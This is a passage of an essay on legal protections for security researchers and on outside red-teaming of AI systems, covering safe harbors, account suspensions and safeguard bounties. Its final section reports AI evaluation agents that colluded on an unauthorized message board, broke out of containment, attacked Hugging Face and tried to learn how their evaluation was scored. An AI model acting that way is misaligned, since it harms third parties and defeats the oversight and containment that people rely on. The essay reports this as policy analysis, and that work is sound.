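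The policy also rules out charges against people who have merely broken a public website's terms of service. The department's manual still contained it in May 2026, with no update since 2022. But the policy is only guidance, and a later administration could withdraw it. It gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court and does not apply to private lawsuits. Some researchers who spoke to Pisaniello and colleagues doubted that gains based on nonbinding guidance would last. A company can also revoke a researcher's permission with a clear cease-and-desist letter, after which the department will treat further access as unauthorized.

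Congress could write the protection into law. Pfefferkorn's Brookings essay describes a 2018 proposal for a safe harbor covering both the CFAA and the copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. Rapid7, a security company, suggested a defense that researchers could raise when someone sues them. Defining who qualifies is difficult, because the definition must deny criminals an excuse without excluding honest people. Drafting such a law is evidently possible, since Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal have all passed laws protecting research within set limits, according to *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*.

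Pfefferkorn prefers to change what counts as a loss. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw without damaging anything, and the vendor spends $6,000 investigating and patching it. Under current law, that $6,000 can count as a loss, and because it exceeds the $5,000 threshold, the vendor can sue the researcher for unauthorized access. If one of the vendor's own engineers had found the flaw, the vendor would have had to pay for the patch itself.

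Under Pfefferkorn's proposal, the cost of fixing a reported flaw could no longer meet the threshold on its own, so the court would dismiss the CFAA claim of the vendor that spent $6,000. If the testing had also crashed a server and the vendor had spent $5,500 restoring it, the vendor could still sue. Congress would need to take care over mixed cases, because a vendor with $6,000 in patching costs and $500 in real damage would try to add the two together. Pfefferkorn would also let courts order a plaintiff who falls short of the threshold to pay the other side's legal fees, which would give researchers some leverage against threatening letters.

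This is the most practical of the remedies because judges don't have to decide who is a genuine researcher. It is also the narrowest, since it doesn't affect criminal prosecutions or lawsuits over broken contracts.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws, along with code to exploit them. The researcher said they had reported the flaws to Microsoft first, and alleged that the company had deleted the account they used for reporting. Microsoft accused the researcher of going outside proper coordination and enabling crime, and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible action by law enforcement. After other researchers objected, Microsoft said it had no intention of pursuing people for conducting or publishing research, but would still work with the police when someone breaks the law and harms customers.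 Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, thinks Microsoft should have said that from the start.

The CFAA is a poor fit for this dispute. Its main offenses concern access to computers, and a researcher can look for Windows flaws on a PC they own. If Nightmare Eclipse did that, it is hard to see whose computer they entered without permission. Publishing exploit code may help criminals, but that is a separate issue from unauthorized access.

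Whether the researcher acted in good faith is less clear. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* advises finders to wait a reasonable time before publishing, and to consider how willing the vendor is to fix the flaw and whether they could withhold some details. If Microsoft did close the reporting account, going public was defensible, because customers needed to know they were exposed. Publishing the exploit code is much harder to defend, because it gave attackers a way to use the flaw before it was patched, and the researcher could have asked an independent coordination body for help instead. A prosecutor could reasonably conclude that releasing the code wasn't "designed to avoid any harm".

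Pfefferkorn's proposal would avoid that argument by protecting anyone who told the vendor about the flaw, however they disclosed it. If Nightmare Eclipse did report first, Microsoft couldn't sue under the CFAA over the cost of the patches alone. But neither her proposal nor the Justice Department's policy would stop a company from mentioning its crimes unit in a public statement. Pisaniello and colleagues found that legal threats are costly and disruptive for researchers even when nobody follows through.

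## What her arguments imply for outside testing of AI systems

People who test AI systems from outside can face the same legal threats as security researchers, and the developer can also close the account they test with. Wheeler doesn't appear to have publicly discussed this kind of testing, so this section infers how her arguments apply to it. Her silence is a little surprising, because SANS, a security training company that had her on its podcast, describes her as an AI researcher specialising in natural language processing.

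Wheeler's closest argument to outside testing of AI systems is about military wargames. In December 2020, she and Amy Ertan, a security researcher, published an essay in Foreign Policy called *NATO, We Want To Go To War With You*. They argued that NATO's wargames wouldn't prepare soldiers for cyberattacks unless the players faced real, independent hackers. Schneier, in *Including Hackers in NATO Wargames*, quotes their example of a vaccine factory, where hackers would show the soldiers that refrigeration and temperature monitoring are critical infrastructure and easy to attack. A military planner might well overlook refrigeration when deciding what to defend.

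The essay supports testing by hackers whom NATO would invite to attack as part of an exercise, while Wheeler's case against the CFAA mostly defends people who test systems without an invitation. AI developers have to decide how much invited and uninvited testing to allow.

### What carries over from software

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the practice from the military and computer security to AI, where it also includes looking for harmful or unintended behaviour by the model itself.

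Evidence from AI testing supports Wheeler's claim that outsiders find what insiders miss. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) cite about twenty studies in which outside researchers exposed weaknesses in AI models. They wrote several of the studies themselves, so they aren't neutral, but the range is impressive. One study dealt with languages that have little written material to train on. A developer's own testers are unlikely to speak every language its customers use, and Longpre and colleagues doubt that in-house teams are large or diverse enough to represent a worldwide public.

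Fear of reprisal also applies to testing AI systems, though the reprisal takes a different form. Someone who suspects a flaw in curl can download the program and test it on their own computer, and nobody can take the copy away. The leading commercial models run on their developers' computers, and outsiders reach them through an account. If the developer closes the account, the researcher loses that project and any other work that depends on the model. Models that anyone can download are an exception.

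This has already happened to Reid Southen, a film artist and a co-author of the safe-harbor paper. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned him while he was investigating how readily its model reproduced images from films. Longpre and colleagues complain of suspensions without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

They also say that many researchers wait for someone else to go first and then copy whatever that person got away with. Some pick tamer subjects, such as written answers instead of images, or share what they find only with close contacts. This resembles the stockpiling that Pisaniello and colleagues found among security researchers, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. It shows that some researchers hold back, but not how many.

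### Flaws without a patch

Unlike the flaw in the search box described earlier, a harmful answer from a chatbot usually has no small fix, because it comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than from a single line of code. The developer can train the model further or add a filter, but either step may only make the harmful answer rarer, and may also make the model refuse innocent requests.

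That weakens the bargain behind CVD, in which the finder waits for a repair before publishing. If a complete repair may never come, the finder could wait forever, but publishing a working method could expose people for years. The sensible compromise is to publish the finding and hold back the method, but researchers have had little guidance on this. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to release their prompts at all.

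Software sometimes has the same problem. NXP couldn't repair the MIFARE chips already in people's wallets, and the Dutch court still let the researchers publish. But that flaw was in one company's product. Developers train language models in similar ways on similar data, so a weakness in one is often in others too. Whoever finds it may have to tell several competing companies, and the slowest can delay publication for everyone.

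Many flaws in AI models aren't security flaws. A chatbot can invent a criminal record for a real person, for example, without giving anyone unauthorised access to a system. The Justice Department's charging policy protects testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which fits this case badly. Longpre and colleagues extend the department's definition to cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy normally forbids. This is practical, but it gives the company considerable say over what counts as a flaw.

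Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reports that the first "Hackers' Almanack" from DEF CON, a large annual security conference, called public red-teaming of an AI model "not possible" because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented. That claim is too broad, because some failures are clear without a specification, such as a chatbot giving out a stranger's medical history. The objection is stronger for political bias or bad advice, where the finder and the developer may disagree about the right answer.

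Reports about models are also harder to check. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a screenshot of one bad answer proves little. A useful report has to give the model's version and how often the problem appeared in repeated attempts. Almost anyone can produce a screenshot, which suggests that an AI developer with an open reporting address would soon receive many junk reports, as curl did.

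### The safe-harbor proposal

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and concluded that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. The bans deter people with bad intentions, but they also apply to researchers. The paper proposed two voluntary commitments for developers.

The first is a legal safe harbor like those in software disclosure policies, except that it covers safety research as well as security. It would deal with the worry about contract law that Pisaniello and colleagues heard most often, because the developer could otherwise sue researchers for breaching its terms of service.

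A technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account, is harder to arrange. A researcher checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may type exactly what a person in danger, or someone trying to hurt that person, would type. The developer's monitoring can't detect her motives. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. A university or nonprofit that the developer trusts could vouch for her account in advance, so that flagged prompts don't lead to a suspension. Or the developer could suspend the account first, but explain why and give her a proper way to appeal.

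Vouching protects a researcher's work better than an appeal does, because with an appeal the experiment is still interrupted. But vouching also favours people a university already knows. Wheeler sympathises with people who are merely curious, and a self-taught hacker with no institution might find nobody to vouch for her, though she could still appeal. A developer could reasonably offer both, but appeals need staff, and Longpre and colleagues think understaffing may already be why some applicants to researcher access programs never get a reply.

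### Two testers

Suppose Ana and Beth are testing the same chatbot. Ana uses her own account and gets the model to give dangerous medical advice that the developer's policy forbids. Beth finds that the feature for saving conversations shows her a stranger's chats.

Beth faces much more legal risk under the CFAA because she obtained information from a part of the system that was closed to her, like the shop customer who changed the number in the invoice's web address. Her motive may persuade a prosecutor not to charge her, but the developer could still sue unless its disclosure policy had authorized the test.

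Ana didn't open anyone else's records. A developer might argue that the model's refusals were a closed "gate" in the sense of *Van Buren*, but that argument looks weak because a refusal limits what the model will write for Ana and doesn't protect a stored file. The Supreme Court did leave some room for argument about what a gate is. Her main risk comes from the terms of service, which she has plainly broken, and the developer can close her account without going to court.

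An AI safe harbor would help Ana most. Beth found an ordinary security flaw, which a conventional disclosure policy may already cover, so the safe harbor would mainly protect her account. She probably has a clearer place to report than Ana does, even though she ran the greater legal risk.

Neither Ana nor Beth can rely on the developer's promise for everything. The developer can authorize Beth to test its computers, but it can't waive the stranger's right to privacy, so she would do better to open two accounts of her own and try to read one from the other. If Ana were testing an image generator, the developer couldn't waive the law that makes some images, including sexual images of children, illegal to make or possess for any reason.

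### What has changed since 2024

Longpre and a larger group of researchers followed up in 2025. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, broad disclosure programs backed by legal safe harbors, and shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone the flaw might affect. The shared infrastructure is the most useful addition to the 2024 paper, because it would spare a finder from tracking down every developer whose model has the same weakness.

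*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasted the formal disclosure processes of security red teams with AI red-teaming, which had only recently become popular.

Some researchers had hoped for an exemption from US copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. The government reconsiders these temporary exemptions every three years, and security researchers already had one. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, refused a similar exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI. The Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered, but thought the obstacles came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. Its reasoning supports Longpre and colleagues' view that the developers themselves have to act.

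HackerOne, the bug bounty company, tried to make this easier in January 2026 with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized, not to take legal action, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. Developers don't each have to write their own terms, and researchers have one set to learn. But adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls.

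Developers have started paying for reports of some model flaws, with restrictions that Wheeler might not like. Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, offering up to $30,000. It excluded harmful content and failures of a model's safeguards, which it asked people to report through the product. Ana's report would therefore have been treated as feedback, though Beth's could have earned a reward.

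Anthropic and OpenAI did each offer up to $25,000 that year for defeating safeguards. Both wanted a single method that worked across a whole range of dangerous questions, and both chose who could take part. OpenAI's program on biological risks also required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The July 2026 guidance on CVD opposes blanket agreements of that kind. But the case for secrecy is stronger here, because the finding might help someone make a weapon and the developer may have no complete fix. Even so, the public ought to learn that the safeguard failed, and a developer can disclose that without explaining how.

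Wheeler's scale of rewards fits these programs reasonably well, because they pay most for the failures that could do the most harm. But the programs leave out testers like Ana, who find smaller problems without being invited to look. By Wheeler's standard, those testers should at least get a reply and some thanks.

### Open or vetted access

AI developers have a good reason to be wary of testers they don't know. A researcher can demonstrate a software flaw on her own machine without hurting anyone, but a model's output may itself be dangerous. A tester who gets working instructions for a weapon has them whether or not she files a report, and anyone who wanted such instructions could claim to be a researcher.

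The stakes of outside testing rise as models improve. WashU's *Managing Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, the one behind Project Glasswing, has found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A developer would want to know a lot about anyone it let probe such a model's safeguards. But the companies in that project were using Mythos to secure software, so their success is little evidence of whether chosen partners are good at finding faults in the model itself.

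Vetting also allows deeper testing. From outside, Ana can't easily tell whether a filter caught her question, the model declined to answer or the website cut the answer short. Longpre and colleagues explain that researchers often need to see the scores a model gives to possible next words, compare the model with its version from before safety training, and keep testing a copy that doesn't change. Developers are unlikely to offer all this to people who haven't been vetted.

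The problem is that the developer chooses which researchers take part. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps them get into its programs. A developer can also favour people who share its outlook or are unlikely to embarrass it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other groups objected that companies shouldn't be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework".

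A developer can promise not to sue strangers who test its system and still block every dangerous request, so the danger of misuse is a reason to keep safeguards in place for them but a poor reason to withhold that promise. The best arrangement is probably a legal safe harbor for anyone who follows published rules, with protected accounts and deeper access for people vetted by an independent body. That would preserve most of what Wheeler wants for uninvited researchers, and an independent body would be less able than the developer to exclude people for being critics.

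### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn when invited to investigate. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated what the agents had done and why, and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August.

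METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

Ana could have typed questions into a chatbot for years without discovering any of this. Hugging Face could investigate the intrusion into its own systems, but the evidence of what the agents had planned together was in the developer's records. The best argument for invited access is that those records held the most important facts, and a developer would never open them to everyone.

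The incident also shows that vetting the testers isn't enough. OpenAI was testing its own agents, but the test harmed a company that wasn't part of it. No safe harbor could have covered that, because OpenAI couldn't authorize an attack on another company's computers. Wheeler and Ertan's hackers would have been safe to invite only if the wargame stayed contained. An AI evaluation needs the same containment, and the developer has to assume that the agents may look for a way out.

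Wheeler's views on investigations suggest that she would want outside testers of AI systems to have more than an invitation. In January 2024 she testified about the Cyber Safety Review Board before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). A door panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines plane that month, and she said she wouldn't be keen on a history of the incident written solely by Boeing. She repeated the call for subpoena power and asked for full-time, independent investigators. She said that in her experience of security incidents, the real answers lay about three layers deeper than what the board was being told.

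METR is a separate organization from OpenAI, so its report is already better than the Boeing history she had in mind. But an invited investigator depends on the developer for documents and access, and the developer can decline to invite anyone next time. John Miller, who represented technology companies at the hearing, warned that subpoenas would make the government's relationship with industry more adversarial. He may be right, and a developer that expects a subpoena might write less down. Wheeler opposed giving subpoena power to the board as it then stood, because some of its members worked for companies that might compete with the ones under investigation. An AI investigator would also need to be independent of such competitors, particularly if it drew its experts from rival developers.

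Another witness, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, drew a connection to AI that Wheeler didn't. He told the senators that the country was building systems of perhaps unprecedented complexity, that some would fail catastrophically, and that people would demand to know why. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the public got an answer partly because METR was allowed to investigate.
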